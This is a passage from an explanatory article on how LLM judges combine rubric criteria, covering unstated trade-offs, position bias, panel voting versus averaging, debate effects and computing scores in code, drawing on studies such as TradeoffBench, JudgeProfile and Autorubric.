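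In the campus example, the interval runs from −0.40 to 0.40, so neither answer wins. Code can find *L* and *U* quickly because a weighted sum always reaches its lowest and highest values at the corners of the allowed range. If the rubric allows any positive weights, an answer wins only if it is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one, a relation known as Pareto dominance.

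A rubric can settle a comparison without exact weights. Suppose the four-criterion rubric required only that correctness count at least as much as completeness, completeness at least as much as clarity, and clarity at least as much as tone. Answer B leads by 2 points on correctness and 1 on completeness but trails by 2 on both clarity and tone. Its overall lead then ranges from −0.25 (with equal weights) to 2 (with all the weight on correctness), so the ranking alone doesn't determine a winner. If the rubric also required correctness to count for at least 40 percent, B's smallest possible lead would be 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.2, so B would win under every allowed weighting.

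Arguably, a plain list of criteria implies that they are equally important. Pan and colleagues accept equal weighting as long as the evaluator declares it. Requiring that declaration seems reasonable when someone has to defend the verdict, though it means a rubric must be more precise than most people expect a list to be.

### Judges told to withhold a verdict

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test how judges handle conflicts between criteria. It contains simple tasks, such as saying whether 66 or 11 is larger, and five pass/fail criteria that code can check: correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. In one pair of answers, both are correct, but one includes all the required working and is too long, while the other is short but incomplete.

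In the main test, the judge doesn't see the texts, only whether each criterion favors A, B or neither. The prompt states the Pareto rule in full, forbids weights, priorities and majority voting, and tells the judge to answer "underdetermined" when the criteria conflict. A judge that names a winner in that case has broken a stated rule, so this is a cleaner test of whether the judge follows instructions than the Arena-Hard study.

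Six open-weight models without reasoning judged 4,200 pairs. They were right on all 2,566 pairs where one answer dominated and all 289 where the answers were equal. On the 1,345 pairs where the scores conflicted, each model sometimes named a winner. Pan and colleagues then swapped the labels A and B to see when the models would still pick the same answer.

| Judge | Named a winner | Same winner after the swap |
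|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.8% | 0% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 10.4% | 7.6% |
| OLMo Hybrid 7B | 17.6% | 4.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 22.4% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 25.7% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4 9B | 81.1% | 13.1% |

The judges kept 577 choices when the order of the answers was swapped, about a quarter of those they made in the original order. All 577 favored the answer that won on more criteria, even though the prompt had banned deciding by majority vote. With pass/fail criteria, a majority vote ranks answers the same way as a plain average, so these judges defaulted to equal weights. The other choices depended on position. GLM-4 chose whichever answer came first on 766 of the 1,345 pairs.

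The layout of the evidence also affects how often a judge names a winner. In another test, which covered all 243 possible combinations of the five comparisons, Qwen3 8B without reasoning named a winner in 79 percent of conflicts when given the results as a list of labels, but in only 8 percent when given them as a table with one criterion per row.

Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem. Three models judged those combinations with and without reasoning. They broke the rule in 2,075 of 9,720 judgments without reasoning (21 percent) and in 2 with it. In one of those two, the model acknowledged that four criteria conflicted with one and still chose the option the four favored.

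When the judges had to read the answers themselves, the smaller reasoning models made more mistakes. Under the same rule, Qwen3 8B named a winner in 84 of 400 conflicts and Qwen3.8 27B in 31, while GPT-6.1 Sol named none. Some of these errors may come from misreading the answers rather than misapplying the rule. Current frontier judges can evidently follow a simple stated rule, at least on short, tidy tasks.

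### A frontier judge without a rule

GPT-6.1 Sol behaved differently on the same 400 conflicts when the prompt didn't explain how to resolve them. It compared the answers on each criterion and gave an overall assessment, and it could explain itself or answer "underdetermined". It named a winner in 176 cases (44 percent). In 119 of those, or 29.8 percent of all the conflicts, it didn't state the priority or rule that decided the winner. Pan and colleagues call this silent value completion. In 52 of the 119, it gave only the criterion results and a verdict.

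The judge was not confused about the facts. It reported a conflict in all 400 cases, and in 153 of the 176 verdicts its comparisons were right on all five criteria. How often it named a winner depended on how lopsided the split was:

| Criteria for each answer | Cases | Named a winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 148 | 5% |
| 2 against 2 | 24 | 8% |
| 2 against 1 | 156 | 66% |
| 3 against 2 | 6 | 83% |
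| 3 against 1 | 42 | 83% |
| 4 against 1 | 24 | 96% |

Whenever one answer led on more criteria and the judge named a winner, it chose that answer. The 2-against-1 row matters most for inconsistency, because the judge settled two thirds of these cases and declined to settle most of the others. The cases differ in *which* criteria conflict, and this may explain the different outcomes. But unless the judge states its reason, a user can't tell why one 2-against-1 split produced a winner and another didn't.

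On more natural text, GPT-6.1 Sol more often named a winner when it reported a conflict, and more often stated its reason. Pan and colleagues gave it pairs from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. It reported a conflict 37 times and named a winner in 36 of those cases. It stated its reason in 29, left it out in six and was ambiguous in one. The 29.8 percent from TradeoffBench is therefore not an estimate of how often frontier judges settle trade-offs without saying so in practice.

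Many prompts don't let the judge disclose anything. Pan and colleagues asked the six older judges which response was better overall and allowed only A, B or a tie as replies. The judges named a winner in 97 to 100 percent of the conflicts in the main comparison set. Yagubyan similarly warns that forced-choice verdicts can overstate the evidence that one answer is better.

### How much do unresolved trade-offs matter?

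Conflicts between criteria are common but occur in a minority of comparisons in the best data available. In HUMAINE, a dataset of human judgments, people compared AI models on four criteria and overall. In 78.0 percent of 30,425 comparisons, one model dominated, meaning the person scored it at least as well as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. The rest were conflicts or complete ties. When one model dominated and the person named an overall winner, they chose the other model only 0.9 percent of the time.

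Pan and colleagues then allowed any weighting that gives each criterion between 20 and 40 percent. This settles conflicts of three criteria against one, since the three must together weigh at least 60 percent. It added 756 decisions, which raised coverage to 80.5 percent. The person had named a winner in 723 of these, and the rule picked the other model in 3.9 percent of those cases. A split of two against one with the fourth criterion tied stays undecided, because the two can weigh 20 percent each, which only equals the one at 40 percent.

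A judge that silently counts criteria will often reach the same verdict as a person. A majority vote across criteria agreed with people's overall choice in about 96 percent of the three-against-one conflicts. Based on the published error counts, it would also have agreed in about 87 percent of the two-against-one conflicts where people named a winner. But such a judge will get about one in eight of these closer conflicts wrong, even when the rubric's author cares far more about safety than about style.

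People don't all settle conflicts the same way either. In 23 of the MultiPref pairs, all four raters agreed which answer was better on each criterion, but the criteria favored different answers. On seven of these pairs, raters chose opposite overall winners. On four of the seven, the raters who disagreed had given identical criterion scores, down to the strength of each preference. The pairs without a conflict produced no such disagreements. The obvious explanation is that the raters weighted the criteria differently, and no improvement in scoring would have removed the disagreement.

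Criterion scores can still matter more than the rule for combining them. Pan and colleagues applied the Pareto rule to 2,707 MultiPref judgments where it produced a winner both from a rater's own scores and from the average scores of the other three raters. The rule contradicted the rater's overall choice in 0.6 percent of cases when it used that rater's own scores, and in 28.8 percent when it used the other raters' average. The rate was about as high with a single other rater's scores (29.9 percent on a slightly smaller set), so averaging was not the cause.

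Like another human rater, an LLM judge may not find a conflict where others did. On the 23 conflict pairs, GPT-6.1 Sol always applied the Pareto rule correctly to its own scores. It still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid replies, because its scores showed no conflict where the four people had seen one. Three smaller reasoning models named a winner in more than half of their valid replies.

Vague criteria probably contribute to such differences. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI rubric for political bias that relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", which political traditions interpret differently. The judge has to choose one interpretation before it can score anything, and a rule for combining scores doesn't specify which one to use.

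### Does a judge use the same weights each time?

A judge with its own fixed weights would be less of a problem than one that chose new weights for every answer. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates how a judge perceives two answers from how it prioritises the differences. In the study, 21 models compared 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and, in separate calls, on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. In one example about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which answer was better. Yet all 19 found one answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable verdict on insight found the other more insightful.

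They then fitted weights that predict each judge's overall choices from its attribute comparisons. These weights predicted about 82 percent of the choices correctly. When they fitted the weights separately to two halves of the data, the two sets nearly matched (a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99, depending on the judge). Weights differed much more between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. Even when they used the same attribute comparisons to fit every judge's weights, Gemma 4 31B weighted following instructions more heavily than correctness, while Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy more heavily than correctness.

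These results support the idea that each judge has its own typical priorities, but they don't show that it applies them consistently. Each half of the data contains thousands of pairs, so a judge whose weights varied widely from query to query would still produce matching averages. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that judges may weigh attributes differently depending on the query, which could explain some of the 18 percent of choices that the equation failed to predict.

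Different priorities also don't fully explain why judges disagree. Judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9 percent of attribute comparisons, but that figure includes only comparisons in which each judge gave the same answer in both presentation orders. On a single reading, judges agreed about attributes no more often than about winners (76.5 against 76.7 percent). When two judges chose different winners, even their stable verdicts on factual accuracy matched only 64 percent of the time.

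Pan and colleagues tested more directly whether their six older judges used fixed weights. For each judge, they looked for a single set of weights that could produce all of its choices on conflicts under the ordinary prompt. No such set existed for any of the six, and even the best set for each judge failed to fit 13 to 32 percent of its choices.

The judges that were most sensitive to the order of the two answers were also the ones that fixed weights fitted worst. Phi-4 was the most sensitive and the worst fitted, followed on both measures by Qwen3 8B and then GLM-4. A judge that tends to choose whichever answer comes first will contradict any set of weights, so position bias may explain much of the misfit. The poor fit therefore does not necessarily mean that the judges changed their weights from query to query.

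### What happens when the same comparison is repeated?

None of this yet shows that missing trade-offs make ratings vary between runs, because a judge could fill the gap in the rubric the same way every time. The closest thing to a test is an experiment in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), which varied the judge's instructions and also repeated each version unchanged. GPT-4.1 compared two closely matched models' fixed answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts, at temperature 0 and on a pinned model version. It judged each pair in both orders, and the average of the two verdicts decided whether the prompt counted as a win, a tie or a loss.

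The default instructions list qualities to consider, including helpfulness, relevance, concision and creativity. An alternative version puts accuracy first, even when the less accurate response is more helpful. Yorke combined each version with two output formats, with and without a sentence saying the task was coding assistance. The table gives the share of prompts whose outcome changed when the judge ran again.

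| Instructions | Reasons before the verdict | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 21.2% | 5.6% |
| Default, coding description | 17.7% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy first | 19.3% | 2.0% |
| Accuracy first, coding description | 19.3% | 3.4% |

If improvised trade-offs caused most of the variation, naming a top priority should have reduced it, but it made no clear difference when the judge reasoned first. When the judge gave only a verdict, the rate fell by 3.6 percentage points both with and without the coding description. This suggests an effect, but there were only two runs of each version. "Accuracy first" is also an incomplete rule, because it doesn't tell the judge how to choose between two equally accurate answers.

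The output format made a much bigger difference. The rates in the left-hand column may be higher because a judge that weighs criteria in writing weighs them differently on each run. A simpler explanation could also fit: a longer text gives small numerical differences more chances to grow. The verdict-only version also dropped several other instructions and raised the share of ties from 18.5 to 43.5 percent, so Yorke attributes the results to whole packages of instructions rather than any single one.

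The 21.2 percent is well above the rates of 0.13 to 9.7 percent that Ayyagari found, probably in part because Yorke chose evenly matched models and combined two calls into each outcome. Outcomes changed more often when the comparison was close. They changed for 43.4 percent of the prompts that a separate run had scored as exact ties, but for only about 5 percent of those with the widest margins. A comparison may be close because strong criteria favor different answers or because the two answers are alike. Yorke's data can't be used to separate these cases because they don't include criterion scores.

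Most of the changes were into or out of a tie. Only 2.0 percent of prompts switched from one winner to the other when the default version ran again. GPT-6.1 Sol showed a similar pattern on the TradeoffBench conflicts when the order of the answers changed. Of 200 pairs, it chose the same winner in both orders for 73, named a winner in only one order for 30, and named no winner in either order for 97. It never chose opposite winners. Both judges seem less consistent about whether to name a winner than about which one to name. Changing between a tie and a win can affect a pass mark or a training reward as much as reversing the winner.

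The earlier example, in which switching between two rules caused 70 percent of the variance in a rating, therefore remains hypothetical. Pan and colleagues repeated some identical prompts, but only in the format that returns a verdict without criterion scores. Repeating another of their formats would be a better test. In that format, they gave GPT-6.1 Sol fixed criterion scores for the 23 MultiPref conflicts but no rule for combining them, and it named a winner in 36 of 45 valid replies. They ran each request only once. If repeating a request changed the winner, the fixed scores could not be the cause.

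## What happens when several judges pool or discuss their scores?

Using several judges can reduce the effect of one judge's unpredictable trade-offs, since they are less likely to all make the same odd choice. But a panel needs one rule for combining criteria and another for combining judges, and the result can depend on which rule it applies first. If the judges discuss their scores beforehand, the order in which they speak can also affect the result.

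### Averaging, voting and discussion

*Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* compares three ways of combining judges that check another judge's work. GPT-4o mini had compared 350 pairs of answers to questions with known solutions, and 61.7 percent of its verdicts were right. GPT-4o mini itself and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored each verdict from 1 to 5 on seven weighted criteria, such as accuracy (weight 0.2) and clarity (0.1). The system kept only verdicts with a final score above 4.5.

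Let Sᵢⱼ be judge *i*'s score on criterion *j*, wⱼ the weight of the criterion and aᵢ the weight of the judge. The weighted average is then

final score = Σᵢ aᵢ Σⱼ wⱼSᵢⱼ

In a vote, code calculates each judge's weighted score and keeps the verdict if more than half of the scores are above 4.5. In a discussion, one model reads the other's scores and the reasons for them before giving its own, and a vote then decides.

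| Method | Share of kept verdicts that were right |
|---|---|
| No checking | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o mini checks its own verdicts | 68.9% |
| Discussion, then vote | 72.6% |
| Weighted average | 75.6% |
| Vote | 77.3% |

The vote's lead over the average doesn't mean much. With two judges, "more than half" means both. Scores of 5.0 and 4.2 average 4.6, so the verdict passes the average but fails the vote. When the judges have equal weights, any verdict that passes the vote also passes the average, so the vote is just a stricter filter. The table doesn't count the correct verdicts that a filter rejects.

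Comparing voting with discussion is more useful, because both methods end in a vote by the same two models. Letting the judges see each other's work lowered the result from 77.3 to 72.6 percent. The paper suggests that opinions converge in discussion, which removes the variety that helps on hard problems. Adding a third step, in which a model summarised the discussion and gave the final scores, lowered the result further, to 65.4 percent. The test set was small, and discussion did slightly better than the other two methods on mathematics.

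### Nine judges can be worth about two

The case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as voters are added, provided each voter is right more often than not and their errors are independent. LLM judges' errors are not independent, so his result does not apply to them.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, *k* judges are worth about

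k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, that is 9 / 4.13, or 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0 percent of the time, but would have been right about 94 percent of the time if the judges had the same error rates and made their errors independently. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9 percent of items. The panel beat its average member, which was right 67.5 percent of the time, but only matched its best member (71.8 percent). On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. However, a developer needs labeled data to find out which judge is best.

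These were classification tasks rather than rubric scoring, but Kohli also found about two effective votes on a set of pairwise preferences. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports a similar overlap in rubric scoring. It compared three LLM judges' verdicts with 84 high-confidence errors made by one of its classifier-like models. The LLMs repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected if their errors had been independent. Choosing judges from different companies may not help much, since *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families under a shared prompt did not make their errors independent.

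Voting can also discard a correct minority judgment. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), three judges decided whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it or conflicted. In almost half of the cases where the panel wrongly took a side, one judge had reported the conflict but was outvoted. Letting the panel take a side only when no judge reported a conflict caught 89 percent of the conflicting cases. But accuracy on claims that the evidence did settle was only 67 percent, compared with 78 percent in a simpler setup.

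### Voting on criteria or on verdicts

Suppose an answer passes only if it is both correct and complete, and three judges disagree:

| | Correct? | Complete? | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Even though every judge has followed the rubric correctly, the outcome depends on how the panel votes. The answer passes if the panel votes on each criterion and then applies the rule, but fails two to one if each judge applies the rule first and the panel votes on their verdicts.

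Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that when some verdicts follow logically from others, no procedure can guarantee a consistent set of results if it treats all judges alike and settles every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

The dilemma isn't rare. If each of three judges says yes to each of two criteria 70 percent of the time, independently, voting by criterion and voting on overall verdicts give different results for about 13 percent of answers. The difference grows with the length of the checklist. Suppose an answer must meet ten criteria, and each of three judges wrongly fails any given criterion 10 percent of the time, again independently. A flawless answer then passes 75 percent of the time if the panel votes by criterion, but only 28 percent of the time if it votes on overall verdicts. The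 gap would be smaller if the judges tended to make the same errors.

Voting by criterion is better for that answer because it removes isolated false alarms and gives reasons that match the result. Voting on verdicts is stricter. If the answer really fails one of the ten criteria, it passes about 2 percent of the time with criterion votes and 0.4 percent with verdict votes. A developer might reasonably prefer either method, but has to choose before seeing any scores. Otherwise, whoever runs the evaluation can use the choice of method to get the result they want, and two queries with identical scores can get different ratings.

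Weighted averages avoid the problem, unlike votes, medians and gates. As long as the weights are fixed and nobody rounds along the way, the formula for the final score above gives the same total whether you add up over judges first or over criteria first.

### Mean or median

Using a median instead of a mean can also change a panel's rating, as Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *DLawBench*. In this benchmark, a model plays a lawyer who interviews a simulated client and writes a memo. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then check the work against lists of facts, questions and legal issues. A judge's score on each list is the share of items the lawyer got right, and the panel's score is the median of the three judges' scores.

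Zhang and colleagues compared the median with the mean on 168,383 three-judge scores. (The counts they list for the seven metrics add up to 195,451, so the stated total may not cover all of them.) On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference ranged from 0.035 to 0.066 across metrics. It was largest on the metric for whether the memo dealt with the right legal issues, where the median and mean differed by more than 0.05 for 51 percent of scores.

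They prefer the median because one unusually harsh or lenient judge can't move it far. If two judges give 1 and the third gives 0, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.67. The median is a good choice if the dissenting judge is usually wrong, but it also removes the effect of a judge who alone noticed a serious mistake.

The benchmark normally takes the median of three judges' scores, but it excludes a judge when the lawyer model comes from that judge's company and takes the mean of the other two. The top five models all come from the judges' companies, so their scores are two-judge means, while the sixth, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, has three-judge medians. Fifth and sixth place differ by only 0.005 on the main legal-reasoning score, and switching between mean and median changes individual scores on that metric by 0.038 on average. Those changes may largely cancel out over many sessions, but such a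 small gap needs checking with the same rule for both models.

The discursive dilemma can also occur in this kind of scoring. Suppose three judges score three items and each judge rejects a different one. Every judge's score is then 2/3, and so is the median. But each item passes by two votes to one, so a panel that voted item by item would give full marks.

### When judges debate

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate makes judges more resistant to irrelevant changes. A judge scored two answers, and a critic whose prompt encouraged it to disagree replied with objections and its own scores. The judge then kept or revised its scores, and the exchange continued for up to three rounds. The researchers compared the result with that of a second debate in which they swapped the order of the answers, lengthened one of them, told the models that most people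 preferred one, or had the models reason through the task first.

Debate made the verdicts less consistent. After one round, the share of verdicts that stayed the same under a change, such as swapping the order of the answers, had fallen in all 72 combinations of judge, critic, dataset and type of change. For swapped answers on MT-Bench, the average share over nine pairings of judge and critic fell from 79 to 70 percent after one round and rose only to 71 percent after two more.

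Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but some of the drop may be ordinary run-to-run variation, because a debate has more steps at which two runs can diverge. Rerunning each debate with nothing changed would show how much each contributes. Either way, a developer who added this kind of debate to stabilise ratings would have made them less stable.

The effect of debate on consistency depends on the critic. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o mini's consistency under swapping was 79 percent without debate, 65 percent with a copy of itself as the critic, and 83 percent after three rounds with a critic modified to ignore the order of the answers. Llama 3.3 70B benefited less from the modified critic, and on the other dataset it was still less consistent than without debate. Having another model read several independent judgments and then decide was also safer than debate, with consistency typically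 within 2 percent of a single judge's.

Speaking order also affects which answer wins a debate. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had one strong model and two copies of a weaker one debate multiple-choice questions for four rounds, using ten combinations of models. Among questions where the two sides started with different answers and one of those answers won, the strong model's answer won 80 percent of the time when that model spoke first and 59 percent when it spoke last. Accuracy was 68.8 percent when the strong model spoke first and 66.4 percent when it spoke last.

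Personality prompts also changed how much influence the strong model had. When it spoke last, telling it to be more agreeable cut its influence by 11 points and the group's accuracy by 5. Telling it to be less agreeable raised its influence by about 10 points and the group's accuracy by about 2. The questions in this experiment had one right answer. A trade-off between tone and completeness has no such answer to correct the group, so agreeableness and speaking order could plausibly matter more there, though the experiment didn't test this.

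### What discussion can add

Discussion can help when judges have found different problems. If one judge finds a false date and another finds a missing warning, both findings may be outvoted, but discussion lets each judge consider the other's.

*You All Need to Hear This* (2026) works this out mathematically for a very large jury whose members each start with part of the evidence. In some cases, the first round of discussion shifts the vote towards the wrong option, and the second shifts it back once all the evidence is public. But if each juror starts with too little evidence, the wrong option wins unopposed in the first round and the discussion stops before all the evidence is shared.

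Xu and colleagues' debates also provide some support. The strong model alone was right 62.3 percent of the time, less often than the group in either speaking order. The weaker model alone was right 41.3 percent of the time, and two copies of it would usually have outvoted the strong model in a plain vote, so the exchange must have moved some weak models towards right answers. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, since each debate contained twelve messages.

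However, judges can share evidence without talking. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), panels looked for faulty steps in other models' reasoning. Majority voting found only 38 to 63 percent of the faults, because judges seldom flagged exactly the same step. Merging the judges' lists captured most of the benefit of having several judges. Deliberation did better than the merged list in four of six panels and worse in two. It also removed duplicates and contradictions, which helps readers even when accuracy doesn't improve.

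Judges may agree more after a discussion because they shared evidence or because they drifted toward each other's scores, so rising agreement doesn't show which happened. To find out, an evaluator needs each judge's score from before the discussion and a trustworthy reference. If the judges are learning from each other, they should correct more mistakes than they introduce, and the discussion should give better results than merging the same judges' independent findings. Running a version in which judges see each other's scores but not the reasons would also help. If their scores change just as much, the arguments aren't causing the change.

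### Disagreement about the rubric itself

Judges may also disagree because a clause in the rubric has more than one reasonable reading, in which case it makes sense to fix the clause. Han and Kim tested an automated way to fix such clauses. For each sub-criterion, they measured how often pairs of judges gave different verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the most contested clauses, up to half of the total. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way. The table gives the results for news summaries.

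| Rubric | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Contested clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the contested clauses raised alpha by 0.069 (95 percent confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092). Agreement with experts changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021), so it may have risen or fallen slightly. Neither kind of agreement improved by the study's criteria on medical conversations or chats about factual topics.

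Han and Kim convincingly explain that the model rewriting a clause lacks information about which reading the human experts intended, so its rewrite may make every judge apply the wrong one. They suggest using disagreement among judges to find unclear clauses, and a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what the clauses should mean.

Sometimes even experts don't agree on how to read a rubric. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 LLM judges marked the same 15 exam answers with the same official rubric and model answers. The rubric gives 0 to 1 points for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning. It doesn't specify which range applies when the conclusion is right but the answer leaves out a decisive section of the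 law.

Three answers had this flaw. One examiner scored them 1, 1 and 2, while the other two scored each between 6 and 8. On the two questions where the problem didn't arise, the examiners agreed with each other as well as a panel of three leading LLM judges did (alpha was 0.75 for both groups). Over all 15 answers, alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three LLMs.

All three LLMs noted the missing section in their explanations for all three answers, but they still gave scores between 5.5 and 7. Of the 26 LLM judges, 22 averaged at least 5 on these answers, which the study counts as in or near the lenient examiners' range. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, and even it gave one of the three answers 5.5. Three answers to one question can't show how common such splits are, but they do show that a panel of LLMs can agree on a point that qualified people dispute.

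Pooling the scores would produce a single score without resolving the examiners' disagreement. On one of the three answers, the examiners gave 1, 7 and 8. The median is 7, which matches the lenient reading. The mean is 5.3, which falls in the rubric's band for "acceptable" reasoning, a category none of the three examiners chose. Adding judges or extending the discussion can't make up for the lack of a rule on how many points to deduct for the omission. The Bar Council would have to set one.

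## How can the combining rule be run outside the model?

With explicit aggregation, the judge returns only its criterion scores, in a fixed format, and ordinary code handles the weights, gates, rounding and ties.

In the running example, the weights are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and a gate caps the rating at 2 when correctness is 2 or lower. Code that applies this rule will always rate answer A, which scored 2, 3, 5 and 5, at 2 and answer B at 3.8.

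A judge that applies the same rule while writing its verdict may do the steps in a different order. If it caps the average of correctness and completeness at 2 before adding clarity and tone, A gets 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6, which rounds to 3 instead of 2.

### Missing and malformed scores

A program also needs a rule for replies that contain no usable score. *SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build business software, has its judge return a score and a short reason in JSON, a standard data format. Code lowers any score above the maximum to the maximum, and if it can't read a reply, it leaves that item out of both the points earned and the points available.

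Leaving an item out can change a rating a lot. If the judge's correctness score for answer A is missing, the other three criteria give (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 0.5 = 3.8, the same rating as B. The gate never applies, because there is no correctness score to check. One garbled reply would move A from 2 to 3.8, even though the code worked as intended.

Asking the judge again is safer. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of reasoning, restricts judges' replies to a fixed structure, which eliminates unreadable ones. It also retries each failed call up to three times. *BenGER* retries malformed replies too, and reports an evaluation failure if it still can't read them.

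A judge may also validly reply that it can't assess a criterion. Autorubric, the framework by Rao and Callison-Burch, lets the developer choose whether to skip that criterion, count it as zero, give partial credit or treat it as a failure. Skipping is the default, which seems risky for any criterion that controls a gate. In one test on 100 chatbot conversations, the judge chose "not applicable" 16 times for a criterion about specificity, and only 6 of those matched the reference labels.

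### Scores close to a gate

A gate still makes the rating jump at its cutoff when it runs in code. If answer A's correctness score is equally likely to be 2 or 3, its gated rating is either 2 or 3.4. The standard deviation of the rating is then 0.7, compared with 0.25 without the gate.

Repeated scoring helps if the judge usually gives the same score. Suppose an answer normally gets a 3 for correctness but drops to 2 in one run out of five. A single run then triggers the gate 20 percent of the time, while a majority vote over five independent runs triggers it about 6 percent of the time. Voting doesn't help with answer A, because its two possible scores are equally likely and the majority is just as unpredictable as a single run.

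The developer also has to decide whether to average the final ratings or to average the rubric scores before combining them. Averaging A's gated ratings over many runs gives 2.7. Averaging its correctness scores first gives 2.5, which is above the cutoff, so the gate doesn't apply and A gets 3.15. Either method is acceptable, but the developer has to use the same one for every answer.

### What Autorubric adds

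Autorubric already implements most of this. It accepts pass/fail, graded and unordered criteria in one rubric, each with its own weight. When several judges score an answer, it can combine their pass/fail verdicts by majority vote, by weighted vote, or by requiring a pass from every judge or from at least one. It averages graded scores by default. It also calculates agreement between judges and, given human labels, kappa for each criterion, so a developer can see which criteria are unreliable.

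Rao and Callison-Burch checked the score calculation against examples worked out by hand, including penalties and missing verdicts. This check shows that the formula runs correctly, but the ratings still depend on the judge. They used the same weights and formula with two judges on ResearcherBench, which has 65 questions for AI research systems and 931 criteria. OpenAI's system scored 0.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 0.77 with Gemini 3 Flash. The judges ranked the three systems in the same order overall, but agreed on the order for only 15 of the 65 questions.

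The framework's results on chemistry exams show how a weighted sum can misrepresent a rubric. On 819 pass/fail verdicts, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human graders 78.0 percent of the time, or 80.7 percent after seeing five graded examples per criterion. But on one question, one criterion gives two points for fully explaining a relationship and another gives one point for partially explaining it. In a separate run, the judge agreed with the graders on the partial-credit criterion for only 5 of 32 answers, mostly because it gave credit where they didn't.

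Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this to the known difficulty of grading partial credit. The rubric's structure may also contribute. The highest human score on the question was 7.9, the sum of all the weights except the one for partial credit, so the graders probably treated the full-credit and partial-credit criteria as alternatives. A judge that sees only the partial-credit criterion can reasonably pass a full explanation, and a weighted sum then awards three points instead of two. Code that counted only the larger of the two awards would prevent the extra point.

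Most of these tests measure agreement with human graders or reference labels, not repeatability. Three runs of the chemistry test with five examples scored 80.0, 80.7 and 81.0 percent, so the total was stable, but individual verdicts may still have changed between runs. On the chatbot conversations, repeated calls to one model agreed on 86 to 98 percent of verdicts, compared with 62 percent for judges from three different model families. However, that study ran each configuration only once, so it couldn't separate the effect of a setting from chance.

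### A replayable calculation and a repeatable judgment

If a system stores its criterion scores, anyone can replay the calculation and get the same rating. They can also try a different gate on old scores without calling the judge again. The judgment itself is repeatable only if a new call to the judge returns the same criterion scores. If the software caches replies, as Autorubric can, a rerun may match perfectly just because the program reused the stored reply, so evaluators have to switch the cache off to test repeatability.

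Criterion scores can be very repeatable when the criteria are narrow. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers about software projects five times, and only 4 of its 510 verdicts changed. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) found that repeatability also depends on who writes the criteria. GPT-5 scored two sets of 100 criteria five times each, and its verdicts changed on 2 percent of the criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9 percent of those written by the weaker Qwen3 32B.

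Even a strict calculation can't make up for poor evidence. In *RubricCraft* (2026), a judge graded each of GPT-6 Astra's outputs on 242 spreadsheet tasks three times. With the study's own rubrics, the pass/fail verdict changed between gradings for 14.5 to 16.5 percent of the outputs. The files contained formulas without their computed values, so the judge had to work out what each formula would produce. Recalculating the files in Excel before grading cut those figures by 7 to 8 percentage points. In one case, the judge gave full marks to a formula that looked right, then found two errors once it could see the results.

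Some criteria don't need a model's opinion. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the judge writes and runs a short program to check anything code can determine from the text, such as a word count or a forbidden term. The judge still decides which criteria to check this way, and it scores qualities such as relevance by reading. When a program determines a verdict, it removes noise from the criterion score as well as from the combination.

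Variation can also come from the rubric. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) points out that judging repeatedly with a fixed rubric measures only the judge's variation. If a model writes a new rubric each time, the scores also vary because the requirements change. The same problem arises when a model writes the rule for combining scores.

### Graph-Structured Rubrics

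A weighted average with one gate takes a few lines of code, but some rubrics have many conditions that depend on each other. Chen and colleagues have a language model translate such a rubric into a small program, which they represent as a graph. The process has four steps.

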